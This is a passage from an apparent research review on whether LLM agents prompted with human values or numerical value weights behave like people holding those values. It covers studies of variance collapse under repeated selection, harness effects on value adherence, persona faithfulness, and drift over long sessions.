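Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, likewise found that a language model's measured social value orientation changes with the wording and order of the questions. Prompting a model with a particular orientation still steered its play in a game of several moves. A test score can therefore be a poor guide to what an agent will do, even when instructions about the same values affect its behaviour.

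### What the inferred weights depend on

An inferred weight depends on what counts as one unit. Abels and colleagues scaled the environmental score so that, at the standard setting, its range matched the range of possible earnings. With weights of 1/2 and 1/2, an agent should trade one token for one environmental point. But the prompt describes the agent only as caring strongly about both. An agent that gave up two tokens for a point would arguably fit that description, even though its inferred weights would be 1/3 for earnings and 2/3 for the environment. Some departures from the numerical weights may therefore be reasonable readings of a vague prompt.

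Each persona and each game was described in only one way, so we don't know how much the results depend on phrasing. The agents also knew the rules their scripted partners followed. An agent with an unknown partner would have to guess what the partner will do, and an observer could easily mistake a bad guess for selfishness.

The researchers also acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision errors. A low contribution can come from indifference to the partner or from heavy discounting. Varied scenarios make it easier to tell these apart, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that well-chosen environments can remove one kind of ambiguity completely. But that proof assumes the agent behaves optimally, which language models don't.

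Choices can also depend on the order in which the plans are presented, which the theory leaves out. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had agents play patients, physicians and operations staff, and choose between pairs of plans for an emergency department. The plans differed in average waiting time and in the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The agents' choices depended largely on which plan came first. Predictions based on order alone improved in only two of the six combinations of model and role when the waiting times and opening hours were added, so a weight calculated from the choices would mean very little in the other four.

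The Preference-Behavior Model has no term for how a prompt presents the options. If an agent tended to choose 5 because it sounds like a fair compromise, the fitted weights might partly reflect that habit.

### Repeating the test with an embodied agent

A household version of this experiment should put the numerical weights in the prompt and include uneven ones, such as 0.6 and 0.4. It would also need a better way to measure gains. In the games, a program calculates every gain from rules available to the agent. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated home, the agent estimates the gains when it plans, and a separate language model scores them afterwards.

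Any disagreement between the agent and the judge over scores would look like a difference in weights. For example, if an agent weights Hedonism and Stewardship equally, but the judge scores every Stewardship gain twice as high as the agent does, the agent would seem to give Stewardship half the weight of Hedonism.

The researchers could avoid this by fixing the gains in advance and telling the agent what they are. This would work well for energy, fullness and the number of dirty surfaces, because a simulation can track them directly. For diminishing returns, the researchers would need to state a formula instead of relying on a judge's opinion. Enrichment has no obvious physical measure, so someone would have to assign points to activities such as reading by lamplight. The test would then show whether the agent follows its weights when it knows the gains, but not whether it understands what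 makes an evening enriching.

The researchers would also have to limit the agent's options. The games offer 11 actions in each round, while a household agent can invent an enormous number of plans. The researchers could offer the agent a few complete plans, but then they would no longer be testing how it comes up with them. Giving it a short list of activities and a fixed amount of time would be a reasonable compromise, because a program could still calculate the score of every combination.

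The homes should be chosen so that agents with similar weights act differently in at least one of them. In the earlier example of playing or cleaning, the agent switched from cleaning to playing at a Hedonism weight of 2/9 in the tidy house and 1/2 in the messy one. Agents with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 would therefore make the same choices in both houses. If cleaning gains (1, 5) in a third, slightly untidy house, the switch point is 4/11, or about 0.36, and only the agent with 0.4 should play. Zhang and colleagues' sweeps couldn't use this method because the starting state never changed.

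Each home would need repeated runs to show how consistent the agent is. The researchers should also shuffle the list of objects and activities in the prompt, in case the agent favours whatever comes first. They would need to record attempts as well as results, since a failed attempt to wipe a table doesn't mean that the agent gives the home little weight. Two value dimensions would be enough to begin with, because a vector of seven has six independent ratios to estimate and would require many more homes and runs.

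Finally, the researchers could fit weights to the agent's choices in some homes and use them to predict its choices in others, as Abels and colleagues did with their games. If the stated weights predicted the choices in the other homes as well as the fitted weights did, and better than another persona's weights, that would be strong evidence that the agent follows the numbers and not only their order.

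## Do agents given human values behave like people who hold them?

Zhang, Sun and colleagues, who developed the Context-Value-Action architecture, ran a small test of GPT-4o to show how unlike a person a value-driven agent can be. They told it to play an IT professional with a score of 0.9 on Self-Direction and between 0.2 and 0.6 on Hedonism. The character has spent all day at a desk debugging software, has eaten chips for lunch and a heavy burger for dinner, and feels groggy and stressed. That evening, the character can go to the gym, have a late-night meal, sleep, or go to a bar with friends.

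In 100 trials, GPT-4o almost always chose the gym when Hedonism was 0.5 or lower. At 0.6, it still chose the gym with a probability of 0.93.

A weighted sum could easily produce this result. Suppose the gym gains 5 on Self-Direction and 1 on Hedonism, while sleep gains 1 and 5. If the weight on Self-Direction is 0.9 and the weight on Hedonism is h, the gym scores 4.5 + h and sleep scores 0.9 + 5h, so they tie at h = 0.9. An agent that always picked the higher score would choose the gym at every setting in the test. But the gym's lead shrinks from 2.8 points at h = 0.2 to 1.2 at h = 0.6, so an agent that makes occasional mistakes would make more of them at 0.6, as GPT-4o did.

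People are less consistent, as Schwartz's money game showed, so a hundred people with these values would probably split between the gym and the other options. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which compared 55 Americans with language models, found only a weak match between people's stated values and the values behind their choices.

The prompt doesn't specify how much each activity gains on each value, so the odd result may come from GPT-4o's estimates of those gains rather than from how it used the weights. If tiredness raised sleep's gain on Hedonism from 5 to 9, the switch point would fall to 0.45, and a maximiser would go to bed at 0.5 and 0.6. GPT-4o may also have misinterpreted Self-Direction. Its published answer describes a workout as bringing back "a sense of control", which sounds like self-discipline. In Schwartz's theory, though, the value is about independence, which a person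 can also exercise by deciding to go to bed.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues call the test preliminary. Their claim that real people with high Self-Direction often rest after an exhausting day is plausible, but they didn't ask any people. They also report no run without the value scores, so GPT-4o might choose the gym whatever its persona, simply because the description is full of junk food and sitting still.

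### Does more reasoning make agents less varied?

Their larger test compares agents with records of what people did. CVABench contains 1.1 million entries from 15,571 users: Yelp reviews, Reddit comments and check-ins from Foursquare, an app where people log the places they visit. The researchers set aside 10% of the users, roughly 1,560 people, for the final evaluation. For each person, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini received examples of their past behaviour and ten value scores from −1 to 1. It then had to write the person's next review or comment, or say where they went next and for how long.

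Each "reasoning" agent drafted an action and then revised it in rounds. In each round, it wrote two more drafts, rated all three on how well they satisfied the person's values, and kept the highest-rated one.

GPV, a tool that uses a language model to infer values from text, then gave every simulated person a score on each value. The researchers compared the variance of these scores with the variance among the real people:

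Var% = 100 × (σ²(agents) − σ²(people)) / σ²(people)

A result of 0% means the agents' scores varied as much as the people's, and −100% means all the agents had the same score. The result was +7.06% with no rounds of reasoning, −35.31% after two rounds and −40.74% after four.

These figures may be standard deviations rather than variances. A more detailed table in the same paper labels the same averages as standard deviations. If that label is right, the variance fell by about 58% after two rounds and 65% after four, so the loss of variety would be larger than the headline figures suggest.

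The averages also hide large differences between values. Here are some of the detailed figures, with the spread among real people as 100%:

| Value | No rounds | Two rounds | Four rounds | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 128% | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Hedonism | 33% | 14% | 11% | 15% |
| Self-Direction | 71% | 86% | 73% | 70% |
| Security | 219% | 148% | 154% | 125% |
| Average of all ten | 107% | 65% | 59% | 51% |

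Averaged across values, the agents without reasoning nearly matched people in spread, but only because they varied too much on Security and too little on Hedonism. After eight rounds, the spread was narrower than in people for seven values but still wider for Security, Conformity and Tradition.

After eight rounds, the agents' average scores were about 0.09 further from zero than people's, on a scale from −1 to +1. Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe this change as polarisation and say that the averages approached −1 or +1, but their figures show a milder shift. The agents also did not split into opposing camps, which would have increased the variance. On Universalism, nearly all of them ended up with about the same score, although they had been given different value scores.

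The evidence that agents lose variety is strong for several values, but the evidence that they become caricatures is weaker. *Shachi* (2025) describes CoMPosT, an earlier measure of caricature that checks whether a persona differs from the model's default character and whether the simulation exaggerates the persona's typical features. A fall in variance can show that agents have lost their individuality, but to show exaggeration, the researchers would have to compare each agent with the person it was imitating, for instance to see whether an agent imitating someone with a mild liking for novelty acted like a thrill-seeker.

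GPV might also score explicit language as strong values. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) asked people and GPT-4o to write the morals of stories, then had language models label the Schwartz values in each moral. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human morals, compared with 2.6% of its own. Gemini found values in far more of the human morals than GPT-4o did, but the gap remained. An agent that writes "I love how this café supports the community" may score higher on Benevolence than a person who gives the same café five stars and writes "great staff".

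Compared with no rounds of reasoning, two rounds raised the share of correct Yelp ratings from 36% to 43%, but lowered accuracy on the attitudes in Reddit comments from 38% to 31% and on the next place visited from 4% to 2%.

### Reasoning or selection?

The way these agents "reason" may explain much of the lost variety. An agent has kept the highest-rated of five drafts after two rounds, and of nine after four. If the drafts' ratings followed a bell curve, the rating of the best of five would have only 45% of the variance of a single draft's rating, and the best of nine 36%. Ratings would also rise with every round. This calculation covers only chance differences between one agent's drafts, but if the agents tended to rate the same sort of text highly, different agents would also come to resemble each other.

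Studies of ordinary reasoning, without repeated selection for values, report much smaller effects:

- In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which simulated experiments from operations management, asking models to explain their reasoning first often brought their answers closer to people's. It did so mainly by moving the average, and did less to reproduce people's spread.
- *OmniSimulator* (2026) found little or no consistent gain from switching on the built-in thinking mode of several Qwen3 models.
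- In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), reasoning made no significant difference to how well GPT-5.2 imitated people's first clicks on a website, though it could make written feedback less diverse.

None of them found the steep collapse that Zhang, Sun and colleagues report. That result is therefore better evidence against repeatedly choosing the most value-consistent action than against reasoning in general. It still matters for a household agent, because a planner that keeps revising its plan for an evening to raise the weighted score does something similar.

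### A verifier trained on people's behaviour

The proposed remedy, the Context-Value-Action architecture, separates writing possible actions from choosing among them. A generator, based on the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, first learns from the human records to predict what a person did, using inputs that include the situation and the person's value scores. DPO then trains it on ten drafts per situation to prefer the draft whose wording is closest to the person's own text over the one furthest from it.

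A separate network, the verifier, then scores the generator's candidates. It converts the situation, the values and the candidate action into lists of numbers, and uses the situation to decide how much attention each value should get. A hard day at work could therefore make Hedonism count for more. The verifier learns from pairs of candidates by reducing this quantity:

−log σ(s(A⁺) − s(A⁻))

Here s is the verifier's score, A⁺ is the candidate closest to what the person wrote, and A⁻ is the one furthest from it. When the agent runs, it picks the candidate with the highest score. The reasoning agents also picked the highest-scoring draft, but their scores measured how well each draft satisfied the values, while the verifier has learned to give higher scores to candidates that resemble human behaviour.

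| Agent | Base model | Yelp rating | Reddit attitude | Next place | Deviation in spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, no rounds | GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 38% | 4% | +7.06% |
| Reasoning, four rounds | GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 31% | 2% | −40.74% |
| Trained on human records | Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 52% | 23% | +18.68% |
| The same, with DPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 52% | 23% | +27.98% |
| Context-Value-Action | Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 53% | 32% | +1.06% |

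The full architecture came closest to people's spread and was the most accurate of these agents on all three tasks. But the reasoning agents differ from it in both base model and training, so the contrast between −40.74% and +1.06% doesn't isolate the verifier's effect. The two trained agents are a fairer comparison because they also run on Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with them, the full architecture's gain is large for the next place visited, modest for ratings and negligible for Reddit attitudes. Most of the improvement in ratings came from training on human records, which raised Qwen's accuracy from 22% to 43%, and the verifier added another 4 points.

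The +1.06% could hide large errors, because it is an average over ten values and errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did for the agents with no rounds of reasoning. The paper breaks the average down by value only for the prompt-driven agents. The average also appears to include Power and Security, which the researchers dropped from another analysis because measurements of those two values were unstable.

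GPV supplies the value scores given to the agents and also measures the values in their output. Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that this doesn't create a self-reinforcing loop, because training ranks candidates against the real text rather than by GPV. That is a fair defence of the accuracy figures, but the measure of spread still depends on GPV.

The same training method rewards similar wording, so a verifier could do well by recognising how a person writes, without using the person's values at all. Some evidence suggests that values play a part. After training, the verifier's internal representations of eight values matched the order on Schwartz's circle with a score of 0.75, up from 0.48, although Achievement ended up beside Self-Direction and Hedonism beside Tradition. A more direct check would be to give the verifier someone else's value scores and see whether its accuracy falls, but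 the researchers report no such test.

### How people and GPT-4o pass the time

In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to a free evening at home than reviews and check-ins are. They asked 176 people to imagine themselves in a room and invent at least three tasks to pass the time with the objects in it, each with a goal and a scoring system. The list of objects had either 32 living-room items or 25, with seven of the more entertaining ones removed, and included either a person or a mannequin. Participants had also filled in questionnaires about their values and thinking style. Together they produced 575 tasks.

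GPT-4o did the same under two conditions. In one it received only the instructions, and in the other it also received a participant's profile, including their values.

| Measure | People | GPT-4o, no profile | GPT-4o with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household tasks | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Tasks built around music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Tasks for several people, when someone else was present | 58% | 29% | 24% |

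When GPT-4o was given a profile, 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic. A separate group of 75 people, who didn't know where the tasks came from, rated GPT-4o's tasks as more mentally demanding, less physical, more novel and slightly more fun than the human ones. If this failure is typical, a household agent might choose evening activities that sound appealing but that few people would actually do.

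The profiles barely changed the mix of tasks. Lu and colleagues conclude that describing values in a prompt is no substitute for a value system that regulates goals, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Human participants who valued openness to change invented tasks that raters found more novel and more fun, but the relationship was weak, and a second dimension, self-interest, predicted neither novelty nor fun. Lu and colleagues don't report whether openness predicted the novelty of GPT-4o's tasks, so GPT-4o may have adjusted its tasks to each profile while its average stayed far from the human one.

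Newer models also choose goals differently from people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a game where players set their own goals. Every model differed more from the most similar human player than the human players differed from the people most similar to them. Asking the models to reason step by step had little effect on this difference.

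### High agreement on questionnaires

Yehudai and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion. They used their one-value prompts to give seven open-weight models a 40-item values questionnaire and five questionnaires about behaviour. The models answered each prompt 100 times.

The researchers simulated a population by mixing answers from the different prompts. The mix that worked best for the values questionnaire gave each value prompt a share equal to the proportion of people in human data for whom that value is dominant. It used the model without any value prompt to represent people with no dominant value.

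They first checked how the ten values correlated in this population. They turned the correlations into a map, with similar values close together, then rotated and scaled it to fit the human map as well as possible. The seven models scored between 0.77 and 0.88, where 1 is a perfect fit.

For behaviour, they correlated every value with every behaviour in the simulated population, then compared the whole set of correlations with the set from human studies. Averaged over the five questionnaires, agreement ranged from 0.46 for Llama 3 8B to 0.68 for Qwen3 235B. It varied more by topic:

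| Questionnaire | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| A game about keeping or donating money | 0.78 |
| Everyday behaviour | 0.73 |
| Personality | 0.64 |
| Which charitable causes to support | 0.45 |
| Helping and sharing | 0.39 |

The best result, from the money game, has the weakest human benchmark, because the human data came from only 46 Israeli students. With a sample that small, a single correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.3. The models' behaviour is also all hypothetical or self-reported. A prompt that describes someone as "helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal" already contains most of the answer to a question about how often that person helps others.

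### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what studies measure. Suppose three values correlate with giving to charity at 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 in people, and at 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6 in a simulated population. Yehudai and colleagues' method would report perfect agreement because the correlations follow the same pattern. Yet they are three times as strong in the simulated population, as they would be in a caricature. A model can therefore do well on this test and badly on one that measures spread or average behaviour.

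In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured this kind of exaggeration, though with demographic personas rather than values. They asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer survey questions as particular people, and calculated η², the share of the variation in answers that a group label explains. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the share rose from about 1.5% to as much as 67%. The more capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. If value labels have the same effect, agents with the same label will be too similar to each other and too different from agents with other labels.

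*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast, in which human groups overlap but the models' versions of them are sharply separated. Such exaggeration can carry over to group behaviour, and *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) connects how designers write personas to polarisation in simulated social networks.

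Agents can also be too alike without any such labels. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), at least 92% of the agents on each of three models behaved as the same cooperative type in a game about a shared resource, and none were free riders. Typically, about 30% of people in experiments are free riders, but that figure comes from a different game.

The form of the persona also matters. When Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description of a value with a filled-in values questionnaire, average agreement on behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The questionnaire is closer to the profiles that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received in the other two studies. Agreement fell steeply for some models, but GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire. A model may need to be fairly capable to infer what someone is like from a list of scores.

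The task probably explains some of the remaining difference. A questionnaire names the behaviour, whereas Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o generate one. GPT-4o might well answer that a tired person would enjoy lying on the sofa, yet never suggest it unprompted. Differences between models are harder to judge, because none of Yehudai and colleagues' seven models appears in the other two studies.

Chen and colleagues' survey also suggests an easy way to restore some variety. When they asked models for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer, the results came much closer to the overall distribution of American opinion. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the gap fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. A designer could likewise ask how likely a persona is to spend a tired evening at the gym, in bed or at a bar, and then draw one option at random. That might produce a believable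 crowd, but it wouldn't predict what a particular person will do. In Chen and colleagues' tests, no model predicted individual answers better than a simple table of how people with the same demographics usually reply.

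## Why does behaviour depart from the stated values, and does it drift?

Suppose a household agent has weights of 0.8 on Hedonism and 0.2 on Stewardship. The living room is a mess, and the weighted sum favours playing, but the agent cleans. It might be able to describe a pleasure-loving persona without acting like one. The language model, or the software around it, might favour cleaning whatever the weights are, or the prompt's wording might have led the agent to clean. The persona might have had no effect from the start, or the agent might have followed its weights early in the evening and then drifted away from them.

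Most of the evidence on these explanations comes from questionnaires, conversations and software tasks, not from simulated homes.

### Describing a value and acting on it

In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince gave GPT-4o-mini a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. For each of the ten values, they wrote one persona that held it and one that rejected it. Each persona came with three descriptive words, such as "freedom", "creativity" and "independence" for Self-Direction. GPT-4o-mini completed the questionnaire 300 times as each persona and 300 times as a "neutral individual".

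Compared with the neutral answers, every persona shifted its target value in the intended direction. Personas that valued conformity or tradition answered much like those that rejected novelty or independence, as Schwartz's circle of values predicts.

Compared with people, however, the persona that valued security ranked the safety of society no higher than the median across 49 cultural groups, and the persona that rejected security still ranked personal safety above that median. A prompt can therefore shift a model's values from their baseline without making them match those of a person who holds the prompted value.

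As in Yehudai and colleagues' study, the persona's description nearly supplies the answers. Hyland and colleagues note that real agents express values through decisions and long-term plans, but they didn't test either.

*Knowing But Not Doing* compares questionnaire answers with choices. The researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice, had two language models write an action for each of Schwartz's ten values, and arranged the actions into 15,000 four-option questions. In one post, a separated mother learns that her son is about to meet his father's new partner, although the parents had agreed to discuss this first. The options include insisting on being consulted in future and focusing on how much the boy will enjoy the day.

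Ten language models answered both the questionnaire and these questions without a persona. Their questionnaire scores correlated with the values behind their choices at only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. The situations may explain much of this gap between stated values and choices. All ten models made almost identical choices overall, with correlations of at least 0.99, and their average choices correlated with people's average at 0.99. This agreement suggests that some options were better advice, whatever the adviser's values.

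A second experiment tested personas more directly. The researchers told four models either to pick the option that best reflected a particular value or to answer as someone who strongly held that value. The models averaged 88.7% accuracy when picking the option and were slightly less accurate when answering as the person. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9% on average and 6.6% for Achievement. On questions where a model had already identified the right option, accuracy fell by as much as 10%.

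The researchers call this "role-play resistance", a term that seems too strong, because people don't always act on their values either. The loss is also far too small to explain results like those in *Robot Values*, where models followed a value at most a quarter of the time when it conflicted with their original choice.

Very small models have more trouble. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory*, Lekkerkerker (2026) gave three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters 64 moral profiles, each a list of six moral concerns marked high or low. The models first stated whether they agreed with a value and then chose an action in a related scenario. In Qwen 2.5, 45 of the 64 profiles reduced contradictions between the two answers compared with no profile, but only 16 did so in Gemma 2 and 13 in Llama 3.2. Even the Qwen result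 is modest, because without a profile Qwen contradicted itself in 480 of 616 scenarios. The thesis compares a model's actions with its own statements, so a model could be consistent and still ignore its profile.

The poor match between models' one-shot choices and their play in economic games also supports this explanation. Overall, an agent's answers about its values are weak evidence of what it will do, but playing a role seems to cause only a small part of the problem.

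### Tendencies of the model and its software

An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and keeps a record of earlier steps. *Agent-ValueBench* tests both influences with 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated software environments. Each task sets two values against each other without naming them, and the agent's actions show which one it prefers.

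For every task, the researchers prepared two example trajectories, one for each value, and turned them into a checklist. A language-model judge gives the agent 0, 1 or 2 points per item. The agent's adherence to a value is:

A = R · Σ wₖyₖ / (2 Σ wₖ)

Here yₖ is the score on item k and wₖ is the item's importance, which is unrelated to a persona's weights. R sets the scale, and the published scores appear to run from 0 to 10. If an agent fully meets an item with importance 3 and misses one with importance 1, its adherence is 10 × 6/8, or 7.5.

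The researchers rank the values with a Bradley–Terry model, treating each task as a contest that the value with the higher adherence wins. The model gives each value a strength θ and sets the chance that value v beats value u at θᵥ/(θᵥ + θᵤ). A value with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in 75% of contests.

The 14 models, from ten model families, had similar priorities when they ran on ReAct without an assigned persona. On Schwartz's values, their average adherence was highest for Security (6.93), Self-Direction (6.80) and Universalism (6.49), and lowest for Hedonism (4.96), Stimulation (5.00) and Benevolence (5.23). A pleasure-loving persona conflicts with this pattern, which is consistent with the household agent cleaning when it should play.

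The low score for Benevolence contrasts with the questionnaire results in *Knowing But Not Doing*, where models ranked it among their top values. The two studies used different models, and the score depends on which values the tasks set against Benevolence. But *Agent-ValueBench* also gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and their priorities differed markedly between the two formats. The paper adds a theorem that an agent's values aren't identical to its model's. The theorem shows only that the two value profiles match when the agent and the model produce the same behaviour, so we still need experiments to measure the difference.

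To measure the effect of the harness, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on ReAct, Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. For each model and value, they compared the highest and lowest adherence across the four harnesses. The gap was over 1 point in 74% of the 93 cases and over 2 points in 26%. For Sonnet, Conformity ranked seventh of Schwartz's ten values on ReAct but second on OpenClaw.

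Some of these gaps are probably noise. The tasks cover 332 value dimensions, with two in each task, so a dimension appears in about 26 tasks on average. If repeated runs of the same task had a standard deviation of 2 points, chance alone would produce a typical gap of about 0.8 across four harnesses. Gaps of more than 2 points are much harder to explain by chance.

The same change of harness can also move two models' scores in opposite directions. Switching from ReAct to Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 and raised Kimi's from 4.18 to 7.67. A designer therefore can't measure a harness's effect on one model and subtract it from another's results.

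The choice of harness may matter less when every harness gives the agent explicit weights, since Zhang and colleagues' five household agents had similar rank alignment. However, commercial harnesses come with long instructions written for other purposes.

*Agent-ValueBench* also tested whether a designer can override these tendencies. The researchers gave each of the three models a target order for five moral values, chosen to differ as much as possible from that model's usual order. They put this order either in a prompt on ReAct or in a skill, a package of instructions built into one of the other three harnesses.

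With the prompt, the models put an average of 1.3 of the five values in the right place, compared with 1 for a random order. With the skill, the average was 3.7 in the harness that worked best for each model. GPT-5.4 reproduced the whole target order on Codex with the skill, but it put none of the values in the right place with the prompt.

This comparison changes the harness as well as the form of the instructions, and it reports only the best of three harnesses for the skill. Picking the best of three random orders would give an average of about 1.8, so selection can't account for the whole result. Sonnet's score for Purity also rose from 3.50 to 9.17 when the researchers added the skill within Claude Code, which is good evidence that the skill itself had an effect. But the published averages imply that Sonnet put three values in the right place with either method, so the improvement came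 from GPT-5.4 and Kimi.

The exact-place measure also gives no credit for near misses. The prompt moved Care from fifth to second in GPT-5.4's ranking, and this counted as a complete miss because the target was first. The figure of 1.3 out of 5 may therefore understate how much prompts influenced the agents.

### A persona that never takes hold

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* tests whether agents express their assigned values at the start of a simulation. The researchers based 1,238 personas on real respondents to the World Values Survey, a survey of beliefs and attitudes in many countries. Each persona had a short biography with details such as age, religion, job and country. It also had a position on two dimensions, either at one end or in the middle:

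- Traditional values (religion, family and authority) versus secular-rational values (science and individual choice).
- Survival values (economic and physical security) versus self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance and creativity).

Pairs of agents then discussed topics such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age. Each agent had about six conversations and kept a summary of the earlier ones. A language-model judge rated each agent on a five-point scale for each dimension, once based on its first two conversations and once based on its whole history.

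Under the strict criterion, a traditional persona counted as faithful only if the judge rated it as leaning or strongly traditional. The lenient criterion also accepted a balanced rating.

| Model | Faithful at the start (strict) | Faithful at the start (lenient) | Later drift (strict) | Faithful with values only (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 68.3% |
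| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 39.0% |

More than half the personas failed the strict test in their first two conversations, while fewer than 7% drifted later. The judge's judgments agreed only moderately with people's, so the researchers treat the percentages as approximate.

These personas were demographic and cultural descriptions, not weight vectors. The last column, for agents without biographies, is more relevant to a value vector. It suggests that the other details in a persona can override its values, perhaps because the model relies on its associations with a country or religion. But this test used only 82 agents, chosen to cover every combination of values evenly. The main group contained more agents with moderate values, who were harder to portray, so this difference probably accounts for some of the improvement.

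Moderate personas seem to be the least faithful, though the researchers don't give a failure rate for each orientation. The share of agents with balanced positions on both dimensions fell from 19.8% at the start to 13.0% with GPT-4o, 7.7% with Gemini and 6.6% with Gemma. The most common change was from traditional and balanced to traditional and survival-oriented, which 12.8% to 21.2% of all agents made. In a statistical model, agents with a clear position on either dimension had lower odds of failure, and those with survival values had the lowest.

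The rating scale may disadvantage moderate personas. The researchers don't explain how they scored these personas, but presumably only a balanced rating counted as faithful. A judge that chose ratings at random would then pass 20% of moderate positions, compared with 40% of clear ones under the strict criterion and 60% under the lenient one. The scale can't explain why all three models moved towards survival values in particular, but the topics might, since discussing unemployment benefits or crop prices could lead anyone to talk about economic security.

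The same problem could affect a value vector with fairly even weights. An agent with 0.5 on Hedonism and 0.5 on Stewardship has no obvious character to play, so its plans may follow its model's usual preferences instead.

Other instructions can also compete with the values. Agents told to be persuasive but not very receptive to other views had 3.3 to 5.0 times the odds of failing, apparently compared with agents told to be both persuasive and receptive. If half of the comparison group failed, 77% to 83% of the less receptive agents would fail. The researchers suspect that asking a model to persuade leads it to look for the most effective argument, whether or not it suits the persona.

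### Different words, different answers

In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated random variation from the effect of wording in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used a 40-item values questionnaire and 1,613 scenarios, each offering a choice between two actions that served competing values. Every model answered every question ten times, and the researchers counted the questions on which its answer changed at least once.

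| Model | Questionnaire items with a changed answer | Scenarios with a changed action |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.5% | 27.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.4% |

This is a strict measure. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time would still change at least once on about 65% of questions. The questionnaire also has six possible answers instead of two, which makes small changes more likely.

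Du and colleagues then paraphrased the prompts, added spelling mistakes and changed the order, labels or content of the options. Mistral's questionnaire answers had never changed across identical runs, but only 20.5% of them matched the originals after minor changes to the prompt. An agent's result may therefore depend on the prompt's wording even if repeated runs always give the same result.

Llama had a different problem in the scenarios, where it tended to pick whichever option came second. As a result, when the researchers swapped the order of the two options, it chose the same action only 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random choice.

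Hyland and colleagues found that format also affected GPT-4o-mini's answers. On what appears to be a scale from 0 to 5, its average score for the security of society was 1.71 when each item came in a separate prompt and 4.28 when all the items came in one conversation. Answers to related items also stopped varying together when the items came separately, and the researchers conclude that context helps the model reason coherently about values. But random variation in one prompt can't carry over to another, so we would expect separately prompted answers not to vary together even if the model's values were perfectly coherent.

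*Knowing But Not Doing* provides the best evidence against prompt wording as a general explanation. The paper tested larger models with five versions of each prompt. Results varied by an average of 9.3% of their mean on the questionnaire, but only 2.5% for choices without a persona and 1.7% for choices in a role. These figures are averages over thousands of questions, so individual answers could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. Still, wording probably can't explain why a capable model repeatedly departs from a persona in the same direction. Wording is a bigger concern when a researcher tests one prompt on a handful of evenings.

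### Does behaviour drift over time?

The low drift rates in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* are only partly reassuring, because an agent that ignores its persona's assigned values from the start and follows the model's usual preferences throughout also won't drift.

Three features of the study may also have kept the measured drift low. The prompt described values to the agents as "deeply ingrained" and changing only with time and repeated engagement. The judge rated the early conversations and the whole history together, which could have made its ratings more alike. The whole history also included the first two conversations, so a late change had to outweigh them to affect the rating.

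Despite these reservations, the main conclusion seems sound for short discussions. Initial failures were so much more common than drift that the true drift rate would have to be many times the measured rate to match them. But the test covered only six conversations, and the agents had no tools and no home whose state could change.

*ContextEcho* (2026) studies much longer tasks, in which agents write and run code. It tests 23 models from ten organisations and reports substantial drift in some, mainly in their tone and how they describe themselves. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, a common way to save space, didn't reliably restore the original behaviour.

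The persona in that study is the model's default assistant character, not a set of assigned values. An agent could become less formal over a long session and still make the same trade-offs. But the results show that a persona can weaken during work with tools, so we can't assume that a household agent that follows its stated values in the morning will still follow them in the evening.

Long-term memory can cause the opposite problem, where a preference lasts but spreads to decisions it shouldn't affect. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored memories of a user's personality traits, such as impatience or concern about costs, and then gave agents professional tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The memories still influenced the settings the agents chose for their tools. Across eight models, the rate of degraded settings was 0.38 to 0.83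 with these memories, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. Prompts and filters for irrelevant memories didn't fully solve the problem.

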